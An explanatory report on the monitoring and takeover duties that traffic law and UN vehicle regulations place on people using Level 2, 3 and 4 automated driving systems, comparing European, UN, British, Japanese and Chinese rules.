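# Monitoring duties for drivers and operators of partially automated vehicles

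## Who drives: the division of work between person and system

A partially automated vehicle steers, accelerates and brakes for part of a journey and depends on a person for the rest. That person may sit behind the wheel or, with some newer vehicles, in a remote control room. Monitoring duties, found mostly in traffic law, determine how much attention the person must give the vehicle while the system drives. The strictest duty requires the person to watch the road at all times. A much lighter one lets the person ignore the road until the vehicle raises an alarm. A duty to check now and then would fall between them, requiring the person to confirm periodically that the system works and that the road and weather still suit it, but allowing other activities between checks.

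The potential benefit of such a check depends on what the vehicle already does itself. Engineers sort driving systems into levels from 0 (no automation) to 5 (the vehicle drives anywhere a person could), and the question of checking arises at Levels 2, 3 and 4. For example, a commuter might join a motorway, switch the system on, cross a stretch where the lane markings have worn away, and leave at an exit forty kilometres on.

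A commuter in a Level 2 car is driving the whole way. The system holds the lane and the distance to the car in front, while the commuter watches the traffic and the system, notices worn lane markings and steers if the car begins to wander. The commuter also judges whether the system should be on at all where the markings are worn.

In a Level 3 car, the commuter can stop supervising once the system is on. The car can handle a short gap in the lane markings by using its digital map or following the vehicle ahead. If the gap goes on too long, the car signals the commuter to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds to give them time to do so. It does the same before the exit.

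In a Level 4 car, the commuter is a passenger until the motorway ends. The car may sound an alert shortly before the exit so that the commuter can drive the rest of the way home, but safety doesn't depend on a response. If the commuter has fallen asleep, the car stops somewhere suitable by itself.

Few people have made this trip at Level 3. Mercedes-Benz and BMW both obtained German approval for Level 3 systems in production cars, but in early 2026 both announced they would drop them. *Autonomes Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), from the German parliament's research service, attributes these decisions to high system costs and low demand.

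### The driving task and its limits

The levels come from J3016, a document SAE International first issued in 2014. The 2021 edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, starts from the driving task, meaning everything that operating a vehicle in traffic demands in real time: steering, controlling speed, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle visible with lights, horn and signals. Choosing a destination or departure time is not part of the task. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed but recognises only some of what happens on the road, so the driver still does the watching and much of the responding. From Level 3 up, the system performs the whole task while it is on.

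A driving automation system works as designed only within its operational design domain, the set of conditions its maker built it for. These can include road type, speed, weather, time of day, or the state of the lane markings. One of SAE International's examples is a system for motorways in slow traffic, in fair weather, with good markings and no construction. Together these conditions form a single domain, and all of them must hold at once, so one patch of roadworks puts the car outside it.

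A person in the car may have no way of telling whether it is still within its domain. A maker may set the domain's limits for commercial as well as technical reasons, so a car that seems to be driving well may already be outside them. A passing change, such as a sudden shower or a briefly hidden lane line, does not necessarily take the car out of its domain, and at Levels 3 and 4 the system itself determines when a change is serious enough to matter.

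SAE International calls the response needed when the system cannot continue driving, because of a fault or because the domain is ending, the fallback. The person performs it at Level 3, and the system performs it at Level 4. At Level 3 the system issues a takeover request ("request to intervene" in J3016, "transition demand" in UK law), an alert telling the person to resume driving promptly, or to stop the vehicle if the vehicle is no longer fit to drive.

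| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering and speed | System | System | System |
| Watching the road and responding | Driver, with limited help from the system | System | System |
| Noticing that the domain is ending | Driver | System, which then requests a takeover | System |
| Fallback | Driver | Person in the driver's seat | System |
| The person's role | Driver | "Fallback-ready user" | Passenger |

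A fallback often ends in what J3016 calls a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The vehicle reaches this state through a minimal-risk manoeuvre. It may pull onto the shoulder, switch on its hazard lights and summon help, or it may stop in its lane.

SAE International and regulators use different terms when the person in a Level 3 car never answers the takeover request and the car brakes to a halt where it is. SAE does not count this as reaching a minimal risk condition and calls it a "failure mitigation strategy". UN Regulation 157, the technical rules for automated motorway driving, requires such a stop after ten seconds without a response, as the legal scholars Meyer and Zurkinden (2025) explain in *Fahrzeugautomatisierungsstufe 3*, and regulators there speak of minimal-risk manoeuvres. The difference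 is more than verbal, because a car standing in a live motorway lane is a poor substitute for an attentive driver. A commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) points out that engineers plan for occasional failures and may even find them acceptable, but that they are still failures.

### A level is a design intention

Makers assign the levels of their own systems. According to SAE International, no amount of testing could conclusively establish a system's level, because the level depends on what the maker intends the system and the person each to do. Someone who falls asleep in the driver's seat of a Level 3 car is therefore still the fallback-ready user, despite failing to perform that role. A prototype that its maker intends as Level 4 is Level 4 even if a test driver supervises it all day.

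The levels describe roles and put no duty on anyone. The current edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), comes with a reminder that it is not a safety standard. Meyer and Zurkinden conclude that only national traffic law can relieve a driver of any duty, and that neither the SAE level nor the vehicle's approval under UN rules does so. For example, Swiss drivers could register a car with an approved motorway pilot, but the traffic code forbade them to let go of the steering wheel until new rules took effect in March 2025.

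Some legislatures have written similar categories into their statutes, though not always under recognisable names. German law uses "highly or fully automated" for what the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages identify as Level 3 alone, so "fully automated" in the statute does not mean that the car needs no driver.

### Faults, and situations the system was not built for

A person monitoring a driving system watches for faults in the system or the rest of the vehicle, and for situations outside the operational design domain, where the car should not be driving itself even when every part works. Either can occur with or without a warning.

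A fault is easier to handle when the system announces it. In an example from SAE International, a radar sensor fails in a Level 3 car, and the system can no longer reliably detect objects in its path. The system issues a takeover request, slows down, and drives on for several seconds while the person gets ready to take over.

J3016 makes the person at Level 3 responsible for reacting to evident vehicle failures, even if the driving system issues no request to intervene. If a tyre blows out and the car pulls hard to one side, the person is supposed to feel it, take over and steer for the shoulder. The same goes for a broken suspension component, which the driving system may not be monitoring. The person is not expected to notice that a mirror glass has dropped out of its housing, since the loss is not apparent and does not affect how the system drives.

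The worn lane markings on the commuter's motorway are the standard example of a vehicle leaving the system's operating domain with warning. The system compensates for a while and then signals the driver to take over.

The unannounced departure is the most awkward of the four. Suppose a motorway system's domain excludes roadworks, and a crew has shifted the lanes with cones but left the old white lines in place. The cameras detect clear markings, the map shows an ordinary motorway, and the car follows a lane that no longer exists. At Level 2 this is an ordinary hazard that the driver is there to catch. J3016 gives no worked example of this kind for Level 3. By its definitions the case should not arise, because makers design every Level 3 and Level 4 system to monitor the limits of its domain and not to operate beyond them. But this is again a statement of intention, and a system can only enforce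 limits it can detect.

Silent failure is the usual name for a fault, or a departure from the operating domain, that the system does not detect or announce. A tire blow-out is a silent failure if the system gives no alert, even if the driver hears it. Silent failures are more dangerous when the driver has no other sign that something is wrong.

The Level 3 division of work leaves nobody to catch an error that the system cannot diagnose and the person cannot feel. The system monitors its own performance, while the person has to be receptive. SAE International distinguishes this from monitoring: somebody who becomes aware of a fire alarm was not necessarily monitoring it. The 2026 wording keeps the same two triggers for the person to take over, with "human driving needed following an alert or evident vehicle malfunction". J3016 does list undiagnosed errors of the driving system among the events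 that someone has to detect on the road, but at Level 3 that task falls to the system that missed the error.

J3016 includes one check, in which the driver verifies that the vehicle is ready for a Level 3 system before switching it on. It has no similar check for the hour that follows, and a periodic check would be an attempt to fill that gap. Whether a brief look would reveal the crew's abandoned white lines depends a good deal on what the person looks at and for how long.

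### The driver in the Vienna Convention

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a treaty meant to keep the rules of the road consistent between countries, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver (Article 8(1)). The driver must control the vehicle at all times and always be able to carry out the manoeuvres required of a driver (Articles 8(5) and 13(1)). The United Nations' status page for the convention lists 91 parties, including Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, but not the United States, Japan or China. Norway joined with a reservation against Article 8(5). The older Geneva Convention on Road Traffic of 1949 also requires a driver.

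Read literally, these articles fit Level 2 but are hard to reconcile with Level 3, because a person who has stopped watching the road can hardly be said to control the vehicle at all times.

The parties loosened the text in two steps, first with a 2016 amendment that added Article 8(5bis). It treats a vehicle system as compatible with the control rules if the system meets international technical rules for vehicles or, failing that, if the driver can override it or switch it off. Meyer and Zurkinden read this as accepting a looser form of influence over the vehicle. The amendment opened the way for countries to allow Level 3 systems that comply with, for instance, Regulation 157. However, the rules still required a driver, and the new paragraph is about the system and does not settle whether the driver may look away, or for how long.

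Article 34bis went further and addressed the driver requirement itself. Eight governments, including those of France, Russia, Sweden and Switzerland, proposed it to provide legal certainty (UN Economic and Social Council, 2020), and it entered into force on 14 July 2022. The article treats the requirement as met while the vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with domestic technical regulations and any applicable international ones, provided that the system's use also complies with domestic legislation on operation.

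How much this changed is open to argument. The British government, which helped to draft the amendment, maintained in the Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Proposal of Amendment to Article 1* (2021) that both conventions had been flexible enough all along and that the new article merely clarified the position. Either way, the practical effect is to pass the question down. The Department for Transport described the aim as letting each country ensure, in a manner that suits its own law, that someone or something still fulfils the duties normally placed on a driver. International work since then has continued on the vehicle side, with formal approval in June 2026 of the first global technical regulation on automated driving systems, as reported in China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026). What the person must do is left largely to national legislatures,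 and they have four different duties to choose from or combine:

- Continuous supervision: watch the road and the system all the time, ready to intervene at once without any signal.
- Readiness to take over: stay able to notice a takeover request and resume driving in time, without watching the road.
- Noticing obvious trouble: take over when plain signs show that the system should no longer be on, even if no request comes.
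- Periodic checks: look up briefly, at intervals, to confirm that the system works and is still within its operational design domain.

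## Continuous supervision

A Level 2 system requires continuous supervision. The driver must pay as much attention to the road as when steering by hand, and must also monitor whether the system is still on, keeping to the lane and slowing for a lorry in front. The driver must correct any problem immediately.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) states that drivers using "driver control assistance systems", its name for Level 2, "shall permanently monitor the environment and vehicle/system performance". UNECE is the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, where governments agree common technical rules for vehicles, and the regulation covers the approval of these systems. The sentence on monitoring is in the introduction, but UNECE notes that the regulation, which binds carmakers, is not meant to set requirements for drivers. The driver's own duty comes from national traffic law, usually from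 the general rule that a driver must be in control of the vehicle.

"At once" has a fairly definite meaning. Makers must ensure that the driver can control everything the system does, even when the system fails or reaches one of its limits, and must allow for the driver's reaction time. A driver who is already looking at the road only has to see the problem and steer or brake, but one who is reading a message must first look up and work out what is happening. By then a car at motorway speed has travelled a long way.

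The driver of a Level 2 car needs no request to step in because the driver is still driving. The car must warn the driver when it detects that it has reached one of its limits, and give notice of a limit it can anticipate. But a maker can also get approval for a system with limits the system cannot detect, if the maker lists them and satisfies the approval authority that the failure to detect them does not affect safe operation. Lane lines that a road crew left in place are a plausible example, and a driver who waits for a warning there may never get one.

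### A glance, a free hand and a phone call

A driver at 130 km/h who looks at the navigation screen for two seconds travels 72 metres in that time. This is compatible with the duty to supervise. All drivers look away now and then, and UNECE's criterion is that the system should keep drivers from doing anything beyond what the rules already permitted in manual driving. Two seconds is also too short to trigger any of the warnings described below. But the same glance is unsafe when brake lights come on ahead, and a driver who takes ten such glances in a row, with only brief looks at the road between them, isn't supervising.

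Taking both hands off the wheel does not in itself interrupt supervision, which depends on the driver watching and paying attention. Keeping hands on the wheel shortens the time between noticing a problem and steering away from it. Many older systems also had no other way to detect whether the driver was paying attention. Whether a driver may let go depends on the system's approval and on national law.

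The duty to supervise covers the driver's attention, but the car can only measure posture and gaze. During a hands-free phone call, the driver's eyes are on the road and both hands may be on the wheel, so no sensor registers that part of the driver's attention is on the conversation. Countries that ban hand-held calls generally allow hands-free ones. UNECE acknowledges that driver monitoring detects physical signs of disengagement and cannot directly assess whether the driver's mind is elsewhere.

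### From hands to eyes

When Tesla introduced Autopilot in October 2015, drivers could at first let go of the wheel, according to *Freihändiges Fahren mit Fahrerassistenzsystemen (SAE Level 2)* (2025), a position paper from the German motoring club ADAC. UN Regulation 79, which covers steering equipment, did not limit hands-free driving to 15 seconds until 2018.

Regulation 79 requires a first warning, a picture of hands on a steering wheel, within 15 seconds of the driver letting go of the wheel. Within 30 seconds, the picture must turn red and a sound must start. The system must switch itself off within another 30 seconds and sound an emergency signal for at least five seconds or until the driver takes hold again. At 130 km/h, a car can travel more than two kilometres before the steering assistance ends, and the driver may still be inattentive when it does.

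The rule also doesn't ensure that drivers pay attention, since a driver can comply with one hand on the wheel while watching a film on a tablet. ADAC adds that drivers could fool the steering-wheel sensors in many cars.

Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, therefore requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. It became part of EU approval law on 1 September 2025, according to NQA's *EU Regulation 2025/1122* (2025), a certification company's legal bulletin. For speeds above 10 km/h, the table gives the latest permitted time for each step, counted from when the driver lets go or looks away. The figures in brackets apply if the car can confirm that the driver is still looking at the road.

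| | Regulation 79: hands off the wheel | Regulation 171: hands off the wheel | Regulation 171: eyes off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | 15 s | 5 s (10 s) | 5 s |
| Stronger warning, with sound or vibration | 30 s | 15 s (20 s) | 8 s |
| Instruction to take control | None | None | 13 s |
| End of the sequence | 60 s: assistance switches off | 25 s (30 s): car begins a safe stop | 18 s: car begins a safe stop |

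Manufacturers may skip steps or start at a later one, and may warn sooner. A car that can propose and carry out lane changes on a motorway must also be able to move, where safe, towards a slower lane or the hard shoulder before it stops.

The car must use the driver's gaze to determine whether the driver is looking away, or head posture if it cannot read the gaze. The maker specifies which areas matter for driving but cannot include the dashboard or the instrument panel, so the timer for looking away runs while the driver checks the speedometer. To stop the timer, the driver has to look back for long enough to suit the situation, with a minimum of only 200 milliseconds. The original regulation left it to makers to deal with a driver who repeatedly looks back for an instant and then away again.

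Regulation 79, the older rule, still applies. A steering function approved under it stays outside Regulation 171 unless its manufacturer declares it part of a driver control assistance system.

### Hands-free on the motorway

The first set of amendments, known as the 01 series, took effect on 26 September 2025 (United Nations, 2025). They allow a system to withhold its hands-on warnings on a motorway at speeds up to 130 km/h (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025). Under these vehicle rules, a driver may then keep both hands off the wheel for the whole motorway journey, provided they keep their eyes on the road.

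In return, the car watches the eyes more strictly. UNECE's *Proposal for the new 01 series of amendments* (2024), the draft that governments voted on with some later changes, sets the latest eyes-on warning in hands-free mode at 5 seconds up to 60 km/h and 3.5 seconds at 130 km/h, with a straight line between them. For a speed *v* between those two values, in km/h, that gives

*t* = 5 − 1.5 × (*v* − 60) / 70

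or about 4.1 seconds at 100 km/h. The time shrinks more slowly than the speed grows, so the car still travels further before the warning: 83 metres at 60 km/h and 126 metres at 130 km/h.

The draft also requires an eyes-on warning when the driver's gaze has not moved for a significant time. This is the closest the rules come to addressing the phone-call problem, since a fixed stare can be a sign that the driver is looking at the road without taking it in. A driver whose eyes move normally during an absorbing conversation would not trigger the warning.

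Other changes address ways drivers get around warnings. Under the published text, a driver who responds to an eyes-on warning and then looks away again for at least a second within the next two seconds gets a new warning immediately. Makers must also design systems to prevent drivers from silencing a hands-on warning by tapping the wheel without taking hold of it. The penalties are also stiffer. The 2024 regulation required makers to lock out persistent offenders for the rest of the trip, but the minimum requirement applied only after the car had begun more than one emergency stop. The draft amendments set a lockout of at least 30 minutes after a single emergency stop, after at most two instructions to take control, or after at most three escalated warnings within half an hour. The car must then ask the driver to read the instructions.

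In hands-free mode, if the system detects an approaching limit that requires hands on the wheel, it must warn the driver at least 5 seconds before reaching it. If it detects the limit later than that, it must tell the driver to take control, unless it can keep assisting with steering once the driver's hands are back on the wheel. The driver must still handle limits the system never detects, even though their hands are farther from the wheel.

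BMW was the first maker in Germany to win approval for a hands-off system under Regulation 171, which it received for the iX3, according to Robotics & Automation News (2025). ADAC notes that BMW and Ford had already obtained special EU exemptions for hands-free assistance in 2023.

The rules changed again with the adoption of a 02 series, listed in *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks UN vehicle regulation. *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), a statement by the European Transport Safety Council, explains that the main change lets the car carry out manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver confirming them. This applies on all roads, including city streets, but the driver may be hands-off only on motorways. A further proposal would define "highway-like" roads as those with at least two lanes, a physical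 barrier between directions, a speed limit of 80 km/h or more and no level crossings or junctions. The draft, available in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), went forward for a vote in November 2026.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) records Norway's concern that longer hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres bring assistance too close to automated driving. China's representative asked whether anybody had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the drafting group replied that each new series added uses and was not meant to fix safety deficiencies in the last one, which does not really answer the question. The chair of the parent working party said it would welcome safety data from any delegation.

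### Warnings for every driver, and China's standard

Since July 2026, every new car in the EU must also have a distraction warning, even if it has no automation. The regulation that requires this (European Union, 2019) lists distraction warnings among the systems with a high potential to reduce casualties. Under its preamble, such systems should work without biometric information, including facial recognition, so a camera may follow the driver's gaze but should not identify the driver.

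The warning must come after 3.5 seconds of looking away at 50 km/h or more, and after 6 seconds at lower speeds. A car therefore travels about 82 metres before the warning at 49 km/h, but only about 49 metres at 50 km/h. At motorway speed, the general distraction rule is stricter than the 5 seconds that Regulation 171 allows a driver in hands-on mode, and at 130 km/h it equals the draft limit for hands-free mode. These limits are the latest times by which a car must react. They do not permit drivers to look away, and a driver who hits a pedestrian after looking at a phone for three seconds cannot use them as a defence.

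The approach is spreading beyond Europe. GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026) reports that countries taking part in the UN vehicle rules voted 35 to none to adopt a UN regulation on distraction warnings based on the EU text. The United States is not a party to the agreement behind these regulations and relies on voluntary federal guidelines, according to Robotics & Automation News.

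China's industry ministry published a mandatory standard for Level 2 systems in August 2026, and it applies from January 2027. City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* reports that some systems judged attention by sensing small pulls on the steering wheel, so drivers hung a weight of a few hundred grams on one side, which stopped the alarms. The new standard requires a wheel that detects the touch of human skin and cabin sensors that monitor the driver's behaviour.

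City News Service also mentions a fatal crash in Jiangxi in October 2025 in which the driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds. The 15-second rule in Regulation 79 would not yet have required a car to give its first warning. Regulation 171 would have required a hands-on warning after 10 seconds at the latest, but that leaves a driver only about three seconds to look up, see a stationary lorry and avoid it.

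### Supervising a system designed not to need it

All these rules impose a strict monitoring duty on people using systems that need supervision. Some laws impose much the same duty on people whose cars are designed to work without it.

Section 38750 of California's Vehicle Code, the best-known wording, defines autonomous technology as technology that can drive without active physical control or monitoring by a person. It requires continuous monitoring only during testing, when somebody must be in the driver's seat "monitoring the safe operation" of the vehicle and able to take over immediately in a failure or other emergency. That person must be an employee or contractor of the manufacturer, or somebody else the manufacturer has chosen. This makes sense because the manufacturer is still finding out whether the prototype works. For vehicles on sale to the public, the section relies on an alert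 instead. If the system detects a failure, it must require the operator to take control, or be capable of stopping completely if the operator does not.

Shenzhen's 2022 regulation on intelligent connected vehicles goes further, covering ordinary drivers of cars with conditional or high automation (Levels 3 and 4). While the car drives itself, the driver must stay in the driver's seat, monitor the car's operation and its surroundings, and be ready to take over at any time. The driver must take over immediately if the car requests it or is in a state unsuitable for automated driving. In Shenzhen, the driver of a Level 3 car therefore has the same duties as a Level 2 driver and may not, for example, answer email on the motorway.

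A car's automation level reflects what its maker intends, so a legislature that has not tested the car may reasonably refuse to rely on the level and require constant monitoring until there is better proof. This argument gets weaker as governments start checking makers' claims themselves. China's mandatory standard for Levels 3 and 4, which takes effect in July 2027, requires, among other things, that a car can pull over or slow down safely by itself after a severe system fault.

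A duty of continuous supervision is hard to enforce in a Level 3 car. Regulation 171 works because the car warns a driver who looks away. A Level 3 car is designed to let the driver look away, so its maker has no reason to fit the same eyes-on warning, and compliance depends on the driver's conscience. Few people are likely to watch the road for an hour in a car advertised as not needing it.

### What the duty buys and what it costs

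The argument for continuous supervision is that it covers silent failures, since the driver doesn't rely on the system for a warning. A driver who is watching may see that the car isn't slowing for a queue, or that the lane now runs between cones. The other duties each let the person look away some of the time, so none of them covers all of these cases. Makers and regulators rely on this protection. UNECE explains that these systems cannot handle every situation and may not recognise certain conditions, and its solution is for the driver to stay in control. It also treats the driver's involvement as compensating for a system that may not follow every country's traffic rules.

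The duty is also simple because the driver is responsible throughout the trip, as in any other car, and never has to work out which of two roles applies.

One objection to supervised systems is that a person who must watch the whole time gains very little. Our commuter's forty kilometres take about 18 minutes at 130 km/h, and a supervised system frees none of that time for anything else. According to ADAC, the cabin monitoring in these cars allows fewer side activities than many people get away with when they drive by hand, so drivers don't get the productivity gain they hoped for. The club still accepts that assistance can relieve the driver, and regards hands-free systems as a step towards automated driving. Its comparison with driving by hand was fairer in 2025 than it is now, because new EU cars without any automation also warn drivers who look away for too long, although those drivers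 don't face a lockout.

ETSC also objects that people will not supervise well. As systems improve, drivers turn from operators into passive supervisors, "a task for which humans are notoriously ill-suited", and looking towards the road does not prove that a driver is ready to act. UNECE's own introduction to Regulation 171 raises a similar concern that the better the system, the more drivers will trust it and the less they will supervise it. Experiments on people who watch automation broadly support this. If it is right, drivers will supervise less completely in practice than the rules require. For example, a driver who has stopped paying attention after 15 minutes could miss a shifted lane while looking straight at it.

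ADAC's objection would favour giving drivers more freedom once the technology can support it, whereas ETSC's is an argument for tighter oversight of Level 2 and against making assistance so good that people forget they are driving.

The weight either deserves depends on how often these systems fail without warning and how often the supervising driver catches the failure. This is hard to determine in Europe. Regulation 171 requires makers to monitor their systems in service, but ETSC points out that the EU has no central agency to monitor crashes involving assisted driving. In the United States, manufacturers must report such crashes to the federal road safety agency, which can investigate them and order recalls.

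## Being ready to take over when the system asks

At Level 3, the person in the driver's seat need not watch the road or the system, but must notice a takeover request and resume driving in time. A driver who answers email throughout the journey may therefore be meeting this duty, although doing the same at Level 2 would break the rules.

Readiness depends on a person's state and position, so a driver may be ready to take over even after twenty minutes without looking through the windscreen. A passenger in the back seat isn't ready, however closely they have watched the traffic, because they can't reach the wheel.

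A sleeping person is clearly not ready to take over. They may not perceive the request at all, and if the alarm wakes them, they have to work out where they are before they can steer.

Headphones are a less clear case because they block only sound, so the driver's readiness also depends on how the car makes its request. Someone playing loud music through noise-cancelling headphones isn't ready if the car only chimes, but probably is if it also flashes a light and tugs the seat belt.

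A driver in a fully reclined seat can see and hear the takeover request but can't work the pedals until the seat has brought them upright, which uses up seconds they need for looking at the traffic. A slight recline does no harm, so a rule against reclining has to specify how far back is too far.

Typing on a laptop is the hardest case. Level 3 is supposed to allow it, and a driver who is typing is awake, upright and able to hear. But both hands are busy, and the laptop may be between the driver and the wheel. The driver is ready only if they can put the laptop down, look up and understand the traffic before the time allowed for the takeover runs out. In experiments, how long this takes varies a lot between people and tasks.

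### Regulation 157, step by step

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) defines driver readiness in terms a car can measure. It covers automated lane-keeping systems on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original text limited these systems to 60 km/h. The version in force from January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h, but a car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself while coming to a safe stop. Like Regulation 171, it binds carmakers, and national law determines what the driver may do.

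The driver can switch the system on only while sitting in the driver's seat, belted and available to take over. The car must also have found no relevant fault, passed its self-check and confirmed that the road and weather are suitable. If one of these conditions lapses later, the car must generally issue a takeover request immediately. Leaving the seat for more than a second or unbuckling the belt triggers this request.

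Drivers can become unavailable without moving. The car must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two separate signs of availability in the last 30 seconds. The regulation's examples include blinking, conscious movements of the head or body, and use of a control that only the driver can reach. When the car has detected fewer than two signs, it must warn the driver. If the warning continues for 15 seconds without a suitable reaction, the car must issue a takeover request.

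Suppose a driver falls asleep at 130 km/h just after giving the last signs of being awake. If the maker uses all the time the regulation allows before the request, and the car then waits the minimum ten seconds before stopping, the sequence looks like this:

| Time since the last signs | What the car does | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 30 s | Warns the driver | 1.1 km |
| 45 s | Issues the takeover request | 1.6 km |
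| 49 s | Escalates the request, with a warning the driver can feel | 1.8 km |
| 55 s | Begins a minimal-risk manoeuvre | 2.0 km |
| 64 s | Stands still, after braking at 4 m/s² | 2.1 km |

A careful manufacturer can do better, because the car may treat the driver as unavailable at any time, for example as soon as their eyes stay shut.

Under the 30-second rule, the car periodically checks the driver. These availability rules don't require the driver to look at the road or the instruments at any interval. The check is also shallow. Under Regulation 171, the car times how long the driver's eyes are off the road, whereas under Regulation 157 the driver can watch a film for the whole journey. Blinks and head movements show that the driver is awake, but not that they would put down a laptop within ten seconds.

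The takeover request must combine a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both. Within four seconds it must escalate and include something the driver can feel, unless the car is standing still. A driver wearing headphones will therefore usually still notice it. Any film or game on the car's own screens must stop when the request begins, but the car cannot stop one playing on a laptop or phone.

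During a takeover request, the car keeps driving. It may slow down, but it shouldn't normally stop. The driver can end the request by taking hold of the wheel, provided the car confirms that they are attentive. Looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the mirrors, or moving the head towards the driving task is enough to confirm this. The driver then takes back full control. The car must not switch from automated driving to lane-keeping assistance, although it may gradually phase out some corrective steering while the driver gets used to the wheel again.

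If the driver doesn't respond, the car starts a minimal-risk manoeuvre no sooner than ten seconds after the request began. It switches on the hazard lights and slows down, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s², to stop in the safest place it can reach. That may be the hard shoulder, or its own lane if it can't change lanes. The driver can take over until the car stops, but after that the system stays off until somebody restarts the engine.

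After a severe fault, such as brake failure, the car may begin the manoeuvre at once. United Nations rule-makers accept that it may then no longer be able to meet the regulation's other requirements, but it must still aim to enable a safe handover. An awake person in the driver's seat could matter most in this situation, though they may also get the least notice.

### The user-in-charge in British law

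The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets out a self-driving test in section 1 instead of using the SAE levels. A vehicle passes if its maker intends it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. It travels "autonomously" if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving". "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. Vehicles are assessed for particular places and circumstances, so the same car can pass on motorways and fail in towns.

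A system that needs a supervising driver can't pass the Act's test. It is less clear whether a system that needs only an occasional check can pass. A person who looks up every ten minutes is hardly monitoring with a view to *immediate* intervention. The test is about what the car is capable of, so a car doesn't fail because someone chooses to watch the road. But if the car were acceptably safe only because somebody looked up every ten minutes, the government would have to explain how it was capable of travelling safely by means of its own equipment. The Act doesn't rule out a duty to check, but it makes it awkward to justify one on the ground that the car needs it.

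Each authorisation must state whether a feature works with a "user-in-charge" or without one. Section 46 defines the user-in-charge as someone who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but isn't controlling it, while a user-in-charge feature is engaged. The Act largely shields this person from liability for how the car drives.

Section 7 covers the takeover request, which the Act calls a transition demand. Where the rules require a car to be able to issue one, the UK Secretary of State must set requirements to secure the following as far as is reasonably practicable. Anyone who might legally be the user-in-charge must be able to perceive the demand, including people with disabilities, so a chime alone would not be enough for a deaf user. The transition period must be long enough for the person to prepare and take control, and the car must keep driving itself safely and legally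 until the period ends. A further alert must mark the end of the period. If the person still hasn't taken over, the car must deal with that safely.

The Act leaves the details to later regulations. Unlike Regulation 157, it gives no number of seconds, and it doesn't list the signs that show a person is ready.

Those regulations were still incomplete in the summer of 2026. On 17 June the Department for Transport opened a consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), on ten draft safety principles for deciding whether a car passes the self-driving test. They set the standard of a careful and competent human driver. Under one principle, cars should drive themselves only within their design limits, recognise those limits and have a strategy for when they might exceed them. None of the principles covers the handover. The department explains that they are about the vehicle, and that the wider regulatory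 framework will address the safety of returning control to a user-in-charge.

This is a defensible way to divide the work, but it leaves out what most concerns the user-in-charge, such as whether they can recline the seat. Under section 2 of the Act, the Secretary of State can't authorise any vehicle until a statement of principles has been approved by both Houses of Parliament and taken effect. Approving the principles would not by itself settle what the user-in-charge may do.

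### Japan and China

Japan amended its Road Traffic Act in 2019, effective April 2020, to let Level 3 drivers look away from the road. Drivers normally may not hold a phone or stare at a screen. The Act lifts this ban while an automated system is driving if the car is properly maintained and the system's conditions of use are met. The driver must also be able to notice immediately if either requirement is no longer met, and then to operate the car's ordinary controls reliably.

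The wording is broader than a duty to answer a request, since the driver has to be able to recognise the change itself. In practice, a driver who is reading will usually learn of the change from the car's alert. But after a failure that triggers no alert, the driver's defence would have to argue that being able to notice the change means being able to notice an alert, and the text doesn't quite support that reading. Japan also forbids using the system outside its conditions of use, whatever the driver is looking at.

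China's requirements apply mostly to the car. China published GB 44721-2026, its mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, on 30 July 2026, according to *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, a notice from SESEC, a European standards liaison project in China. It replaces a voluntary standard from 2024. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers passenger and goods vehicles but not automated parking, as Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) also reports.

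China's GB standard has an appendix on monitoring the driver's ability to take over. The foreword to the March 2026 version, available in English in IGARR's *China updated GB standard for intelligent and connected vehicle safety requirements* (2026), lists changes to this appendix and the addition of another with extra requirements for Level 3 on expressways. EVMagz, a motoring site, says the draft requires sensors and biometric systems to ensure that the driver is present and alert.

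The draft also required Level 3 cars to carry out a minimal-risk manoeuvre by themselves if the driver didn't respond. According to *China drafts new safety standards for autonomous driving systems* (2026), an article on the Malaysian motoring site paultan.org, the cars had to be able to change lanes and park where they wouldn't obstruct traffic, for instance if the driver had a stroke. This goes beyond the minimum in Regulation 157, which still lets a slow-moving system stop in its lane.

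Level 3 drivers in Shenzhen must still watch the road under the city's rules. A car that meets the national standard could classify a driver there as fully able to take over even while the driver is breaking the local rule.

### The global regulation of June 2026

Regulation 157 covers only lane-keeping systems on motorway-type roads. On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted a general framework for automated driving systems, in two versions. Countries that approve vehicles under UN rules get UN Regulation 185. Others, including the United States, can write Global Technical Regulation 26 into their own law. Regulation 185 isn't settled yet, because it fails if more than a fifth of the parties object within six months of the notice given on 30 July (United Nations, 2026).

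AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle-security company, explains that the regulation separates systems that need a fallback user (ADSF-1) from those that don't (ADSF-2). In an ADSF-1 system, the car must verify that the person is ready before handing over control. If nobody is available or the person doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to what the regulation calls a "mitigated risk condition".

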